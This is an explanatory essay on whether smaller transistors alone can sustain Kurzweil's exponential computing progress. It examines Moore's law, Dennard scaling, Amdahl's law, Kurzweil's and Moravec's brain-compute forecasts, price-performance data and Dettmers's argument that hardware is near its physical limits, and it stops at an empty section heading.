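# Can smaller hardware alone sustain Kurzweil's exponential progress, and what else must improve?

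## What is being claimed, and how progress in computing is measured

Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor and futurist, argues that the computing power a dollar buys grows exponentially, multiplying by about the same factor in every equal period, and that this growth drives progress in technology as a whole. Under what he calls the law of accelerating returns, each generation of technology helps to build the next, so progress is at least exponential. For decades, the best-known way to make computing cheaper was to shrink transistors, the tiny electrical switches inside a processor, so that more of them fit on the same area of silicon. Shrinking has now slowed. Whether exponential growth can continue without it depends partly on physics and partly on what one claims hardware can do.

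### Three claims

Someone who expects hardware to carry progress may mean any of these:

1. Shrinking alone is enough. Smaller transistors bring more and cheaper computing, and nothing else has to improve much.
2. Better hardware of every kind is enough. Shrinking may stop, but new materials, chip designs, memories and ways of joining chips can keep computing power growing, and the rest of progress will follow.
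3. Hardware drives progress only together with other advances. More computing power matters a great deal, but algorithms, data and the supply of energy have to improve as well.

Evidence against one of these claims may not weaken another. A hard limit on transistor size would refute the claim that shrinking alone can sustain progress, but not the broader claim that better hardware can. A long record of growing computing power cannot show that hardware is enough if algorithms were improving over the same years.

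The phrase "Moore's law" adds to the confusion because it has several meanings. Soft Machines' *Moore's Law, past and future*, a blog essay on miniaturisation, distinguishes three: a forecast of the number of transistors on a chip, a looser statement that computing power grows exponentially and gets cheaper, and a shorthand for accelerating technology in general. The essay argues that the growth in transistor numbers has ended, that the growth in computing power is debatable, and that different technologies improve at different rates.

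Gordon Moore himself forecast only the number of components on a chip, and his forecast was about cost. Moore, then head of research at Fairchild Semiconductor, drew a line through just five data points, for the years 1959 to 1964, according to the Computer History Museum's *1965*. The line showed the number of components per circuit that gave the lowest cost per component. Packing more components onto a piece of silicon spreads its cost over more of them, but a more complex circuit is also more likely to contain a defect, so beyond some point the cost per component rises again. Moore (1965), in *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, put the cheapest point at 50 components, observed that it had been doubling roughly every year, and extrapolated to 65,000 components by 1975. In 1975 he slowed the forecast to a doubling every two years, which is the version most people know, though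 most have forgotten the condition about cost.

### Why smaller transistors were better

A transistor on a chip has two contacts, the source and the drain, with a channel of silicon between them. A third terminal, the gate, lies over the channel, separated from it by a very thin insulating layer. The voltage on the gate controls an energy barrier in the channel. Lowering the barrier lets current flow from source to drain, which switches the transistor on, and raising it switches the transistor off. Designers wire these switches into circuits that compute simple functions such as AND and NOT, and combine those circuits into processors.

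An ideal transistor uses energy only when it switches, to charge or discharge the wires and gates connected to its output. The energy per switch is proportional to CV², where C is the capacitance of those wires and gates (the charge they hold per volt) and V is the supply voltage. Power is therefore proportional to CV²f, where f is the switching frequency.

In 1974 Robert Dennard and colleagues worked out what happens when a manufacturer shrinks everything in proportion, voltage included. The National Research Council's *The Future of Computing Performance* (2011), a report on the limits that power sets to computing, reprints their rules. One step goes like this:

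- Multiply all lengths and the voltage by 0.7. Capacitance also falls to 0.7 of its old value, because the wires are shorter.
- A smaller transistor switches sooner, so the frequency can rise by 1/0.7, or about 1.4 times.
- Each transistor takes up 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 of its old area, so about twice as many fit on the chip.
- The energy per switch falls to 0.7 × 0.7² = 0.34 of its old value. At the higher frequency, each transistor draws 0.34/0.7 = 0.49 of its old power.

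Twice as many transistors, each drawing half the power, give off the same heat per square millimetre as before. The National Research Council's *The New Global Ecosystem in Advanced Computing* (2012) derives the same result. With k = 1/0.7, power per unit area changes by k² (transistors per area) × 1/k (capacitance) × k (frequency) × 1/k² (voltage squared), which equals 1. Moore had noted in 1965 that shrinking allows higher speed at the same power per unit area.

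Each generation of chips had twice as many transistors, each 1.4 times faster, so it offered nearly three times the computing for about the same electricity and money. While this lasted, the claim that smaller hardware alone could sustain exponential progress was a fair approximation.

Dennard's recipe only approximates what happened. Horowitz, Alon and colleagues report in *Scaling, Power, and the Future of CMOS* that manufacturers held the supply voltage at 5 volts from the early 1980s to the mid-1990s to keep chips compatible with existing systems, which meant they were not following the recipe at all. Meanwhile, clock frequency roughly doubled with each generation, although the recipe allows only a factor of 1.4. Designers made up the difference by dividing a processor's work into shorter steps, so that less had to be done in each clock cycle. After correcting for manufacturing technology,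 the National Research Council found that Intel's Pentium 4 was about six times faster than the older i486 and drew 23 times the power. Because of that correction, smaller transistors can't explain any of the sixfold gain. People often credit shrinking alone for the growth in single-processor performance, which exceeded 50% a year for sixteen years.

### Why the voltage stopped falling

Dennard scaling ended because of heat. Electrons have a spread of thermal energies, so a few always have enough to cross the energy barrier in a switched-off transistor, which produces leakage current. To run a chip at a lower supply voltage without slowing it down, designers also have to lower the threshold voltage, which sets the height of the barrier. By the National Research Council's figures, every 100-millivolt reduction in the threshold multiplies leakage by about ten. Thresholds used to be around 800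 millivolts, where leakage was too small to matter, and halving that raises leakage about ten thousandfold. Making the transistor smaller doesn't help, because the spread of electron energies depends on temperature, not transistor size.

Horowitz and colleagues found that supply voltage fell in step with feature size from the mid-1990s until the 130-nanometre generation of chips, then slowly if at all. The Shape of Code's *Dennard scaling a necessary condition for Moore's law* (2026), a blog post that derives the scaling rules, puts the practical minimum at about one volt. It also describes a second leak, through the insulating layer under the gate, which became serious once that layer was less than seven atoms thick. Manufacturers dealt with this leak in 2007 by changing the layer's material, but they had no comparable fix for the voltage.

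The effect on the arithmetic is drastic:

| Quantity after one step | Voltage shrinks too | Voltage stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Transistors per unit area | × 2 | × 2 |
| Frequency | × 1.4 | × 1.4 |
| Energy per switch | × 0.34 | × 0.7 |
| Power per transistor | × 0.49 | × 1 |
| Power per unit area | × 1 | × 2 |

A chip that was already as hot as its cooling allowed could not handle twice the heat. The maker could fill only half the area with circuits running at the new speed, and would then get 1.4 times the old performance instead of nearly three times. The industry responded by no longer raising clock speeds and by putting several slower processors on each chip, which helps only when programmers can divide the work among them.

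The Shape of Code dates the break to 2007, but Constantin writes in *The Transistor Cliff*, an essay on what the end of Moore's law would mean for AI, that clock speeds had been flat since 2004. The title of the Shape of Code post seems too strong. Transistor density kept rising for years after Dennard scaling stopped, so Dennard scaling cannot have been strictly necessary for that growth. Without it, though, chip makers could no longer run all the extra transistors at full speed within the same power.

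### Four measures that came apart

The choice of how to measure progress has mattered a lot since Dennard scaling ended, because the measures had improved together until then. Transistor density is the number of transistors per unit of chip area. Speed is the number of operations per second. For AI, the usual operation is the floating-point operation (FLOP), which is one addition or multiplication of numbers in a format like scientific notation. Price-performance is speed per dollar, adjusted for inflation. Energy efficiency is operations per joule, or equivalently FLOP/s per watt, since a watt is one joule per second.

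After 2004, transistors became denser but no faster, and clock speeds stayed flat. Constantin reports industry figures in which the cost per transistor stopped falling in 2011 and then rose, even though manufacturers kept packing transistors more tightly. By the criterion Moore used in 1965, which included cost, Moore's law was therefore over by about 2011. People who say it lasted longer are counting transistors without considering their price.

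Price-performance has kept rising while density levels off. Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI, compares two Nvidia processors for AI work, the P100 of 2016 and the recent GB300. The newer chip costs about 5.5 times as much in constant dollars and has roughly 200 times the performance, so a dollar buys about 37 times as much performance. If transistors have not been getting cheaper, this gain must come mainly from other improvements.

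Price-performance is also an imperfect measure. Epoch AI uses the peak speed on each chip's specification sheet, which real programs seldom reach. It prices Nvidia's chips at what customers pay, including Nvidia's profit margin, but Google's at what Google pays its manufacturing partners. A cut in Nvidia's margin would therefore count as progress even if no chip had changed. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) counts only the purchase price, not electricity or cooling, and leaves out any gain from better software.

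Energy efficiency has improved at a similar pace. According to Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024), it doubles every two years, and Nvidia's H100 chip performs up to 1.4 trillion operations per joule. AI's total electricity use has still risen because, as Epoch AI's *AI energy use* points out, demand for computation has grown faster than efficiency.

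Some sources give growth per year and others a doubling time. If a quantity grows by a fraction g each year, it doubles in ln 2 / ln(1 + g) years. Epoch AI finds that the price-performance of the AI chips buyers chose has risen by 49% a year since 2023, which gives a doubling time of 0.693/0.399, or 1.7 years. The 90% confidence interval for the growth rate runs from 36% to 66%. Over ten years, the lower rate gives a factor of about 22 and the upper one about 160. The estimate also rests on only twelve quarters of data, and a smooth exponential fits them poorly, because growth was 6% a year until mid-2024 and then close to a doubling every year as buyers moved to a new generation of Nvidia chips.

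Training compute, the total number of operations used to train a model, reflects spending as well as hardware progress. For leading language models it has grown fivefold a year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026). Developers achieve this by using more chips and running them for longer, as well as by buying better ones. The cost of training has been rising by a factor of 3.5 a year, while price-performance has improved by a factor of 1.49. Together these account for roughly the fivefold growth, so most of it comes from higher spending.

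### Amdahl's law

Suppose that hardware did keep getting faster, by whatever means. How much faster would the work get done? In 1967 Gene Amdahl, a computer designer at IBM, gave a discouraging answer for machines with many processors, and the reasoning applies much more widely. Take a job that lasts one hour, and let p be the share of that hour that an improvement affects. If the improvement makes that share s times faster, the job now takes (1 − p) + p/s hours, so the overall speedup is

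1 / ((1 − p) + p/s).

If p is 90%, making that part ten times faster speeds up the whole job 5.3 times, and making it a hundred times faster speeds up the job 9.2 times. Even infinite speed would give only a tenfold speedup, because the other 10% of the job takes as long as before. The returns shrink well before that limit, because after the tenfold improvement the unchanged part already takes more than half of the running time.

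Amdahl (1967) argued from how real programs behaved, without using equations. About 40% of executed instructions were "housekeeping", the management of data, which had to run in sequence. Amdahl thought designers might halve this share but were very unlikely to cut it to a third of its size, and so put the limit at five to seven times the speed of a single processor. He concluded that effort spent on parallel processing was wasted unless sequential processing improved by nearly as much.

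Amdahl's law assumes a job of fixed size, but people who get a bigger machine tend to give it a bigger job. Justin Rattner of Intel observed in a 2007 note printed alongside Amdahl's paper that the sequential part of a scaled-up problem can become negligible, and large numbers of processors are then very efficient. AI developers have scaled up in this way, training larger models as they acquired more chips. But this avoids the limit only if the part that hasn't been sped up stays small as the job grows, and some parts do not. Constantin estimated, around the time of GPT-4, that even the most efficient training runs spent 40% of their time on calls to memory, and larger runs need more such calls. If arithmetic became infinitely fast and memory stayed as it was, those runs would be at most 1/0.4 = 2.5 times as fast.

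The same calculation can be done for a laboratory or an economy, though p is much less certain. The hardware-alone claim would hold there only if the steps that faster computers do not speed up took a very small share of the time, or if people found another way to shorten them.

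## Kurzweil's case that exponential growth outlives any one technology

Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, argued that computing would keep getting cheaper after transistors stopped shrinking, because a new technology takes over whenever an old one runs out. He expected Moore's law to end by 2019 at the latest, when the features of a transistor would be only a few atoms wide. Even a firm limit on transistor size is therefore no objection to his argument, though a long slowdown with no new technology to replace the old one would be.

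### Five technologies on one curve

The main evidence is a chart of 49 calculators and computers from the whole of the twentieth century. For each machine, Kurzweil plotted how many calculations per second $1,000 would buy, adjusted for inflation. Integrated circuits enter the chart late, because engineers invented them only around 1958. Kurzweil counts five technologies in all, and on his chart price-performance was already rising through the first four:

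1. Electromechanical calculators, like the machines that tabulated the 1890 US census.
2. Relays, which are switches that an electromagnet opens and closes.
3. Vacuum tubes, as in the computer that predicted Eisenhower's election victory for the broadcaster CBS.
4. Separate transistors, as in the computers behind the first space launches.
5. Integrated circuits, the technology that Moore's law describes.

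Kurzweil holds that each technology follows an S-curve, improving slowly at first, then fast, then slowly again as it nears its limits. The next technology begins improving rapidly at about that time, so the S-curves together form a continuing exponential. He proposed three-dimensional circuits, perhaps made from carbon nanotubes, as the sixth computing technology in this sequence.

The chart's line also bends upwards. Steady exponential growth is a straight line on a logarithmic scale, so the bend means that the growth rate itself was increasing. By Kurzweil's reading, price-performance doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by 2000.

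Kurzweil expects a new technology to take over whenever an old one reaches its limits, because advances in computing help produce further advances. Engineers use existing computers to design new ones, and as computing gets cheaper, people invest more money in improving it. He argues that an evolving technology draws mainly on its own earlier results and on human ingenuity, which don't run out as food does. Its growth therefore need not end the way it did for rabbits in Australia, which multiplied until they ran short of food. He accepts that matter and energy ultimately limit computing, but he doesn't expect it to reach that limit this century.

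In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, gives a more down-to-earth account of how an industry gets past a barrier. He recalls that engineers in the mid-1970s expected progress to stop soon because the finest details on a chip were approaching three micrometres, barely more than the wavelength of the light that printed them. Research laboratories already had solutions that production engineers had hardly noticed, and manufacturers paid to develop them once the need was acute. This is good evidence that confident predictions of an end can be wrong. But the repairs Moravec lists, such as light of shorter wavelength and better insulators, all kept the same technology going rather than replacing it with another.

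In his later book *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil (2005) reports that the features on a chip halved in length every 5.4 years, which doubled the number of components per square millimetre every 2.7 years. Price-performance doubled about once a year, so over those 2.7 years it rose more than sixfold while density only doubled. Some of the difference also came from shrinking, since smaller transistors switched faster, and some came from better processor design. Kurzweil also notes that disk storage, which does not depend on transistors, became exponentially cheaper through the work of different engineers at different companies.

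Kurzweil argues for a sixth computing technology by generalizing from four earlier transitions. Those transitions suggest that another will come, but they don't show how long a gap between technologies might last. In his 2005 book, he expected three-dimensional molecular circuits to take over when Moore's law ended, by about 2020. They have not, and the processors people buy today are still silicon integrated circuits.

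### The equations

Kurzweil also put the feedback into a small mathematical model. Let V be the computing power that a dollar buys, W the world's knowledge of how to build computers, and N the amount people spend on computing. With C₁ and C₂ as constants, the model assumes that

V = C₁W

dW/dt = C₂NV

Under the first equation, every addition to knowledge adds the same amount of computing power per dollar. Under the second, knowledge grows at a rate proportional to all the computing people can buy, which is spending multiplied by computing per dollar. Replacing V in the second equation by C₁W gives

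dW/dt = C₁C₂N × W

Knowledge therefore grows in proportion to itself, at the rate k = C₁C₂N. If spending stays constant, so does k, and W = W₀ exp(kt), an ordinary exponential. V grows in the same way because it is proportional to W.

Now let spending grow exponentially too, as N = N₀ exp(gt), and let k stand for the growth rate at the start. The growth rate of knowledge at time t is then k exp(gt), and adding up that growth over time gives

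W = W₀ exp[(k/g)(exp(gt) − 1)]

This is a double exponential, with an exponential inside the exponent. Its doubling time keeps halving at regular intervals.

In 2001, Kurzweil printed a different formula for this case, V = a × (b^(ct))^(dt), where a, b, c and d are constants. Raising a power to a power multiplies the exponents, so this equals a × b^(cdt²), with t squared in the exponent. This growth speeds up much more gently than a double exponential. Its growth rate rises by the same amount each year, so if the doubling time halves between year 10 and year 20, it takes until year 40 to halve again. The model would produce this result if spending rose by a fixed sum every year instead of a fixed percentage. In an appendix to his 2005 book, Kurzweil restated the model as rates of change and arrived at a true double exponential.

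The slip did not affect the forecasts, because Kurzweil made those with a separate curve, fitted to the historical machines, which has the right form:

calculations per second for $1,000 = 10^(6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11)

The fitted curve is hard to reconcile with the model, though. In the model, the growth rate of V increases exactly as fast as spending. In the fitted curve, it increases 3.4-fold in a century, or about 1.2% a year. Yet the 2005 book reports that chip industry revenue grew by 18% a year from 1958 to 2002, or more than a thousandfold in total. On Kurzweil's figures, the growth rate of price-performance only about doubled in that time, as the doubling time fell from two years to one. Chip revenue is a rough stand-in for N, and part of its rise was inflation, but neither can explain a gap that large. The production of knowledge sped up far less than spending rose, which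 is what one would expect if research has diminishing returns.

Kurzweil calls his first equation conservative because independent inventions multiply each other's effects instead of adding to them. That may be true of existing inventions, but the next one could still be harder to find.

### From cheap hardware to capable machines

The forecasts compare this growth with the human brain. In 2001 Kurzweil estimated what a brain does as follows:

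10¹¹ neurons × 10³ connections per neuron × 200 calculations per second per connection = 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second

The fitted curve implies that $1,000 would buy the computing capacity of one human brain around 2023, and that one cent would buy it around 2037. By 2049, $1,000 would buy the equivalent of ten billion brains.

In the 2005 book, Kurzweil bases his estimates of the brain's computation on programs that reproduce what a part of the brain does without imitating every neuron. A simulation of the circuits that locate sounds needed about 10¹¹ calculations per second for at least 0.1% of the brain's neurons, which scales up to 10¹⁴ for the whole brain. A simulation of part of the cerebellum, which helps to control movement, needed about 10⁴ calculations per second per neuron, or 10¹⁵ for the whole brain. Kurzweil settled on 10¹⁶ to be cautious. He allowed 10¹⁹ for copying a particular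 person's mind, where the details inside each neuron might matter. His estimates run from 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁹, a factor of 100,000.

Kurzweil did not think that hardware alone would make a machine intelligent. In the 2001 essay, he calls it "a necessary but not sufficient condition" and says that the software matters even more. He expected researchers to get that software largely by scanning the brain and copying its methods, and in 2005 he thought it would arrive about a decade after the hardware. In the Edge interview *The Singularity*, he says that many observers accept the hardware forecast and that the software is the controversial part. He therefore holds that hardware drives progress only together with other advances.

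Kurzweil expects the Singularity, a change so rapid that it breaks with all earlier human history, in 2045. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* reconstructs his reasoning as an extrapolation of hardware progress combined with a guess at how much computation it would take to transform society. He expects that in the mid-2040s $1,000 will buy 10²⁶ calculations per second and the world will spend about $10¹² a year on computation. That would add 10³⁵ calculations per second of capacity each year, a billion times his estimate for all human brains combined. This calculation covers only hardware, and the software would also have to be ready in time.

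Moravec relied on hardware more openly. He argued that AI improves at about the pace at which its researchers get faster computers, and he attributed the field's slow start to a lack of computing power. Computers became a hundred thousand times more powerful between 1960 and 1990, but a typical AI program still ran at about one million instructions per second (1 MIPS), because research groups multiplied and bought ever cheaper machines. From 1990 the power available to each program doubled yearly, reaching 500 MIPS by 1998, and machines began to read text, recognise speech and drive across country. Moravec compared computing power to a flood rising over a landscape of human skills. Arithmetic was long submerged, chess and theorem proving were going under, and social interaction and hand-eye coordination stood on the peaks.

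Moravec estimated how much computing power it would take to match the human brain, starting from the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. The retina detects edges and motion at about a million points, ten times a second. Robot vision programs needed about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching a retina takes a billion instructions per second, or 1,000 MIPS. The brain is about 100,000 times larger, so he estimated that matching it would take 100 million MIPS, or 10¹⁴ instructions per second. He expected cheap computers to reach that in the 2020s.

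Moravec offered chess as a check on the estimate of the brain's computing power. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, did the work of a 3-million-MIPS computer, about a thirtieth of the estimate for a brain. Moravec thought Kasparov could plausibly apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. But he couldn't independently measure that share, so the agreement adds little support for the estimate.

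The thirty-year freeze is better evidence, though for a narrower claim. It suggests that fast computers were necessary for AI to progress, and Kurzweil would agree, but it can't show that good programs appear once computers are fast enough. Moravec writes that chess machines improved because they could search ten million times as many positions, and also because of "a handful of good ideas", which people had to pick out by trial and error.

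### Testing the forecast for 2023

A consumer graphics card available in 2023 is a fair test. The main difficulty is deciding what counts as a calculation. Chips work faster on shorter numbers, which take fewer bits to store and are less exact. The chips are also much faster at multiplying matrices, the main operation in artificial neural networks, because they have special circuits for it.

*super exponential versus exponential growth in compute price* (2023), a post on the forum LessWrong, lists prices and speeds for several chips. A commenter on the post gives fuller figures for Nvidia's RTX 4090, which cost $1,600. The last row of the table applies only to networks in which half the stored numbers are zero in a regular pattern, which lets the chip skip them.

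| Arithmetic on the RTX 4090 | Peak FLOP/s | FLOP/s for $1,000 | Shortfall against 2 × 10¹⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|
| General circuits, 32-bit | 82 trillion | 5.1 × 10¹³ | 390 times |
| Matrix circuits, 16-bit | 330 trillion | 2.1 × 10¹⁴ | 97 times |
| Matrix circuits, 8-bit | 661 trillion | 4.1 × 10¹⁴ | 48 times |
| Matrix circuits, 8-bit, half zeros | 1,321 trillion | 8.3 × 10¹⁴ | 24 times |

So the 2001 forecast fell short by a factor of between 24 and 390. Inflation narrows the gap a little, because Kurzweil counted in constant dollars and US consumer prices rose by roughly 70% between 2001 and 2023. The 8-bit shortfall is therefore nearer 28 than 48. But the gap could also be wider, because these are peak speeds and because a chip's specification counts a multiplication and an addition as two operations, while one could argue that a connection in the brain does both in a single calculation.

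Much of the error comes from Kurzweil's assumption, in his figures for 2000 and later, that the simple calculations of a neural network cost at most a hundredth as much as conventional ones, particularly on partly analogue circuits. Computing did move to neural networks, as he expected, and manufacturers built special circuits for them. But those circuits are digital, and on the RTX 4090 their 8-bit matrix arithmetic is only eight times as fast as general 32-bit arithmetic.

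Moravec's forecast was much more accurate. It required 10¹⁴ instructions per second, and in 2023 $1,000 bought about half that many operations per second in general 32-bit arithmetic and twice that many in 16-bit matrix arithmetic. An arithmetic operation is not quite the same as an instruction, but this is remarkably close for a 25-year forecast.

Both men expected $1,000 to buy the equivalent of a brain in the 2020s, but Kurzweil's estimate of the brain's computing power was 200 times Moravec's, so he expected the money to buy 200 times as much computing. Whether the card matches a brain therefore depends on the estimate used. In 8-bit arithmetic, the card is four times as fast as the 10¹⁴ calculations per second at the bottom of Kurzweil's later range, but it falls short of 10¹⁹ by a factor of about 24,000. Another commenter on the LessWrong post argues that 200 calculations per second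 for each connection is too high by at least a factor of ten, because a connection does useful work fewer than ten times a second. Reducing Kurzweil's original estimate tenfold would leave the card short by a factor of about five.

Kurzweil was not worried by such uncertainty, writing that if he had underestimated the brain's computing power a thousandfold, the Singularity would come only about eight years later. A thousandfold increase takes ten doublings, so he is right only if computing power per dollar doubles in less than a year. If each doubling takes two years, the delay is twenty years. The delay therefore depends on how fast computing has been getting cheaper.

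### The dispute over the data

Critics questioned the curve early on. In *The Lives and Death of Moore's Law*, the technology researcher Ilkka Tuomi examined the various versions of Moore's law and concluded that the data had never supported the common ones. He attributed the chip industry's rapid development to unusual economic conditions, above all a lasting imbalance between supply and demand, and thought those conditions were changing.

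Tuomi examines Moore's 1975 explanation of how chips had come to hold 64,000 components since 1959. Moore attributed a factor of 20 to larger chips, a factor of 32 to finer details, and the remaining factor of 100 to clever circuit and device design. Tuomi objects that the 64,000-component chip did not exist, and that the one Moore cited probably had about half as many components. Even then, clever design would have contributed a factor of about 50, more than the 32 from shrinking.

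The economist Arnold Kling explained what Tuomi's findings meant for Kurzweil. The data seemed to show computing power per dollar doubling perhaps every three years. Over twenty years, that rate multiplies it by about a hundred, while yearly doubling multiplies it by a million.

Kurzweil published a reply to Tuomi in 2003 and kept the curve in his 2005 book. He generally argues that transistor counts are the wrong measure because price-performance also reflects improvements in design. In the book, he compares two computers he used. The first, an IBM machine he used as a student in 1967, cost millions of dollars and ran at a quarter of a MIPS. The second, which he owned in 2004, cost $2,000 and ran at 2,000 MIPS. The cost per MIPS had fallen by a factor of about eight million, which is 23 doublings in 37 years, or one every 19 months. That is much faster than Kling's three years but slower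 than the yearly doubling Kurzweil reported for the end of the period, though he adds that counting the gains in memory and software would shorten the time.

Other researchers' collections of data support the exponential better than they support the upward bend. AI Impacts' *Trends in the cost of computing* (2015) compares four of them and finds that instructions per second per dollar have grown tenfold about every five years since the 1940s, which means doubling every year and a half. Growth was uneven, though. The economist William Nordhaus found growth of less than 30% a year in the 1960s and 1970s and around 80% a year from 1980 to 2001. A smooth double exponential would not include such a slow period. Before the 1940s, progress was small or unclear. One collection shows tenfold growth in twenty years, while Nordhaus found that computing became more expensive. This weakens the claim that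 the first technologies on Kurzweil's chart were already on an exponential path. The collections are also not independent of one another, since two of the four draw on data that Moravec gathered.

Grace (2017), in *Price performance Moore's Law seems slow*, examined the theoretical speeds of graphics processors and a large set of benchmark results, and found that growth appeared to have slowed. Computing had been getting ten times cheaper about every four years, but the same drop now seemed to take about twelve. Grace warned that the data were poor and full of conflicting numbers. She also suggested that long-run charts look convincing because they cover ten or fifteen powers of ten, so a point can be wrong by a factor of a thousand without spoiling the trend.

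The slowdown that Grace found did not last. Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* puts the doubling time at 2.1 years for graphics processors used for machine learning and 2.5 years for graphics processors in general, which means a tenfold gain every seven or eight years. Since 2023, the doubling time has been 1.7 years, but Kurzweil's curve had it falling below one year by then.

The LessWrong post defends the curve against measurements of this sort. It argues that a short run of recent data captures only one technology, which may be near the flat top of its S-curve, so a forecaster who relies on that data will miss the next technology. The post adds AMD's RX 7600, a $270 graphics card, to Kurzweil's chart and concludes that the trend has held since 1900. This is hard to reconcile with the 2001 formula, which gives about 10¹⁶ calculations per second for $1,000 in 2023. The card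 delivers 8 × 10¹³ per $1,000 in 32-bit arithmetic, which is less than a hundredth of that figure, but the difference is easy to miss on a chart of that scale.

Grace's slow years did give way to faster ones, which lends some support to the reply about S-curves, but that reply could excuse a slowdown of any length. The post also makes a more specific prediction. If the double exponential holds, computing should be very roughly a thousand times cheaper by 2030 than in 2023, compared with ten times on an ordinary exponential. A thousandfold gain requires growth by a factor of 2.7 every year. Growth has averaged a factor of 1.5 a year since 2023, and even the most recent rate, close to a doubling every year, is too slow.

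The updated figures in Kurzweil's latest book, *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), also fit the ordinary exponential better. By then, a dollar bought about 11,200 times as much computing as in 2005, which implies a doubling roughly every 16 months. The 2001 formula implies a gain of about 220,000 times between 2005 and 2023, about twenty times as large. Kurzweil still expects the growth to continue after transistors reach their physical limits, but he describes the trend on the book's logarithmic chart as a roughly straight line.

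## The case that physical limits will stop the growth

Kurzweil's critics can accept that every technology follows an S-curve, but they doubt that a new technology will always be ready when the old one levels off. Richard Jones, the physicist who writes Soft Machines, argues that physical or economic limits eventually end the exponential growth of any single technology, so continued progress depends on a steady supply of new ones. Kurzweil would agree, but he expects the growth of computing to produce that supply. Jones doesn't think this is guaranteed, because some technologies stagnate or even go backwards.

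### Buying more chips

Transistor density is already levelling off, and its growth is no longer exponential because each doubling takes longer than the last. Computing power still increases through better software, specialised chips and new ways of packaging them, but Jones wonders whether these will bring diminishing returns. During the best two decades of Moore's law, engineers achieved the same large percentage gain again and again, for a thousandfold increase in total.

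The remaining method is to buy more chips. If chips do not improve, a second data centre costs as much as the first and adds the same amount of computing, so computing grows only in proportion to spending. Jones says that demand for AI computing is growing exponentially and supply has to keep up, whereas in the 1980s and 1990s the supply of computing grew exponentially and people looked for ways to use it.

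Even with chips improving, spending on training leading language models has had to rise by a factor of 3.5 a year. Without better chips, it would have to rise fivefold a year to keep up the same pace, a 125-fold increase over three years instead of a 43-fold one. Even the lower rate cannot last. Nvidia sold $115.8 billion worth of products in its latest quarter (Shilov, 2026, *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*). If those sales grew by a factor of 3.5 a year, they would overtake today's world economy, a little over $100 trillion a year, within five years.

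Jones's argument doesn't show that the growth must stop soon. Spending can grow exponentially for a long time, as chip revenue did from 1958 to 2002, so bigger purchases also contributed to growth in the period that Jones admires. The problem is that spending is now growing far faster than any economy.

Epoch AI's *Predicting GPU Performance* forecasts that progress in graphics processors (GPUs) will stop between roughly 2027 and 2035, assuming that transistors cannot shrink below about 0.7 nanometres. GPUs would then reach 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ FLOP/s in 32-bit arithmetic, only 1.2 to 12 times the speed of the RTX 4090. The forecast relies on transistor size and the number of processor cores, which explained almost all of the progress in data on 1,948 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021. But a model based on these two factors misses the gains from shorter numbers and matrix circuits, so the forecast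 is of little use for predicting AI progress unless those gains are also running out.

### Dettmers's argument

Tim Dettmers argues in *Why AGI Will Not Happen* (2025) that digital computing is close to its physical limits. He is an assistant professor at Carnegie Mellon University and a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, known for methods for running neural networks on numbers stored in fewer bits. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do whatever people can, and Dettmers includes physical work.

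Dettmers starts from the premise that computation is physical. To compute something useful, a machine has to bring distant pieces of information together and combine them. Smaller transistors reduce the resources needed to combine information, but Dettmers holds that the resources needed to move it grow with the square of the distance. For example, the caches, which are small memories on a processor, all use the same technology, but the larger ones are slower because their data sit further from the arithmetic circuits. So as transistors shrink, memory takes more resources relative to arithmetic, and it now fills almost the whole area of a chip. Dettmers writes that a manufacturer could easily build a chip that performs 10¹⁹ operations per second, but could not supply it with data fast enough to make it useful.

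Distance also causes problems between buildings. Ana Maria Constantin (2026) reports in *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* that SpaceX ran into communication delays and mismatched chips when it tried to connect its Colossus 1 data centre to its others.

Dettmers also claims that linear progress needs exponentially growing resources. Kurzweil thought that inventions multiply each other's effects. Dettmers accepts this for completely independent ideas, but says most ideas within a field refine earlier ones, so each adds less than the last. His example is particle physics, where experiments costing billions of dollars have mostly ruled theories out.

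Better chips used to offset this cost. Suppose each equal improvement in AI quality takes ten times as much computing as the one before. If price-performance grows 49% a year, a fixed budget buys ten times as much computing after 5.8 years, so developers can make one such improvement every 5.8 years without spending more. If chips stop improving, the next improvement costs ten times as much as the last, and the one after that a hundred times as much. Dettmers believes AI developers are now in this position.

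He dates the peak of GPU performance per cost to around 2018. Since then, he argues, manufacturers have relied on features that they can add only once:

- 16-bit numbers
- circuits for multiplying matrices
- high-bandwidth memory, which consists of memory chips stacked beside the processor
- circuits that move blocks of data without occupying the rest of the chip
- 8-bit numbers
- 4-bit numbers

Number formats can only get so much shorter. Halving the length of the numbers roughly doubles how many a chip can process, but a 4-bit number can be halved only twice before it is a single bit. Dettmers, who has studied which short formats work best, expects any further change to save memory but reduce speed, or the reverse. He still expects some help from better memory, cheaper packaging and better connections between the chips in a rack, though he thinks improvements in those connections will run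 out in 2026 or 2027. He concludes that "maybe one, maybe two more years of scaling" remain. He does not expect a superintelligent AI to sustain the trend, because it would face the same diminishing returns and could not speed up the development and manufacture of memory chips.

Performance per dollar rose 37-fold from Nvidia's P100 to its GB300, which seems to contradict the date of 2018. Dettmers would attribute that gain to the features on his list. But transistors also shrank through a series of inventions that engineers could use only once each, as Moravec's examples show, and such a series produces steady growth as long as people keep adding to it. Dettmers therefore needs to show that engineers have nothing left to add to his list. His evidence is strong for number formats and weaker for everything else.

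Another study of the same chips gives him some support. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) describes specialisation as a workable way to raise performance "at least temporarily", and notes that gains in GPU speed have generally come with higher prices and greater energy use. Ordinary processors in the late twentieth century improved without those increases.

### How much performance goes unused

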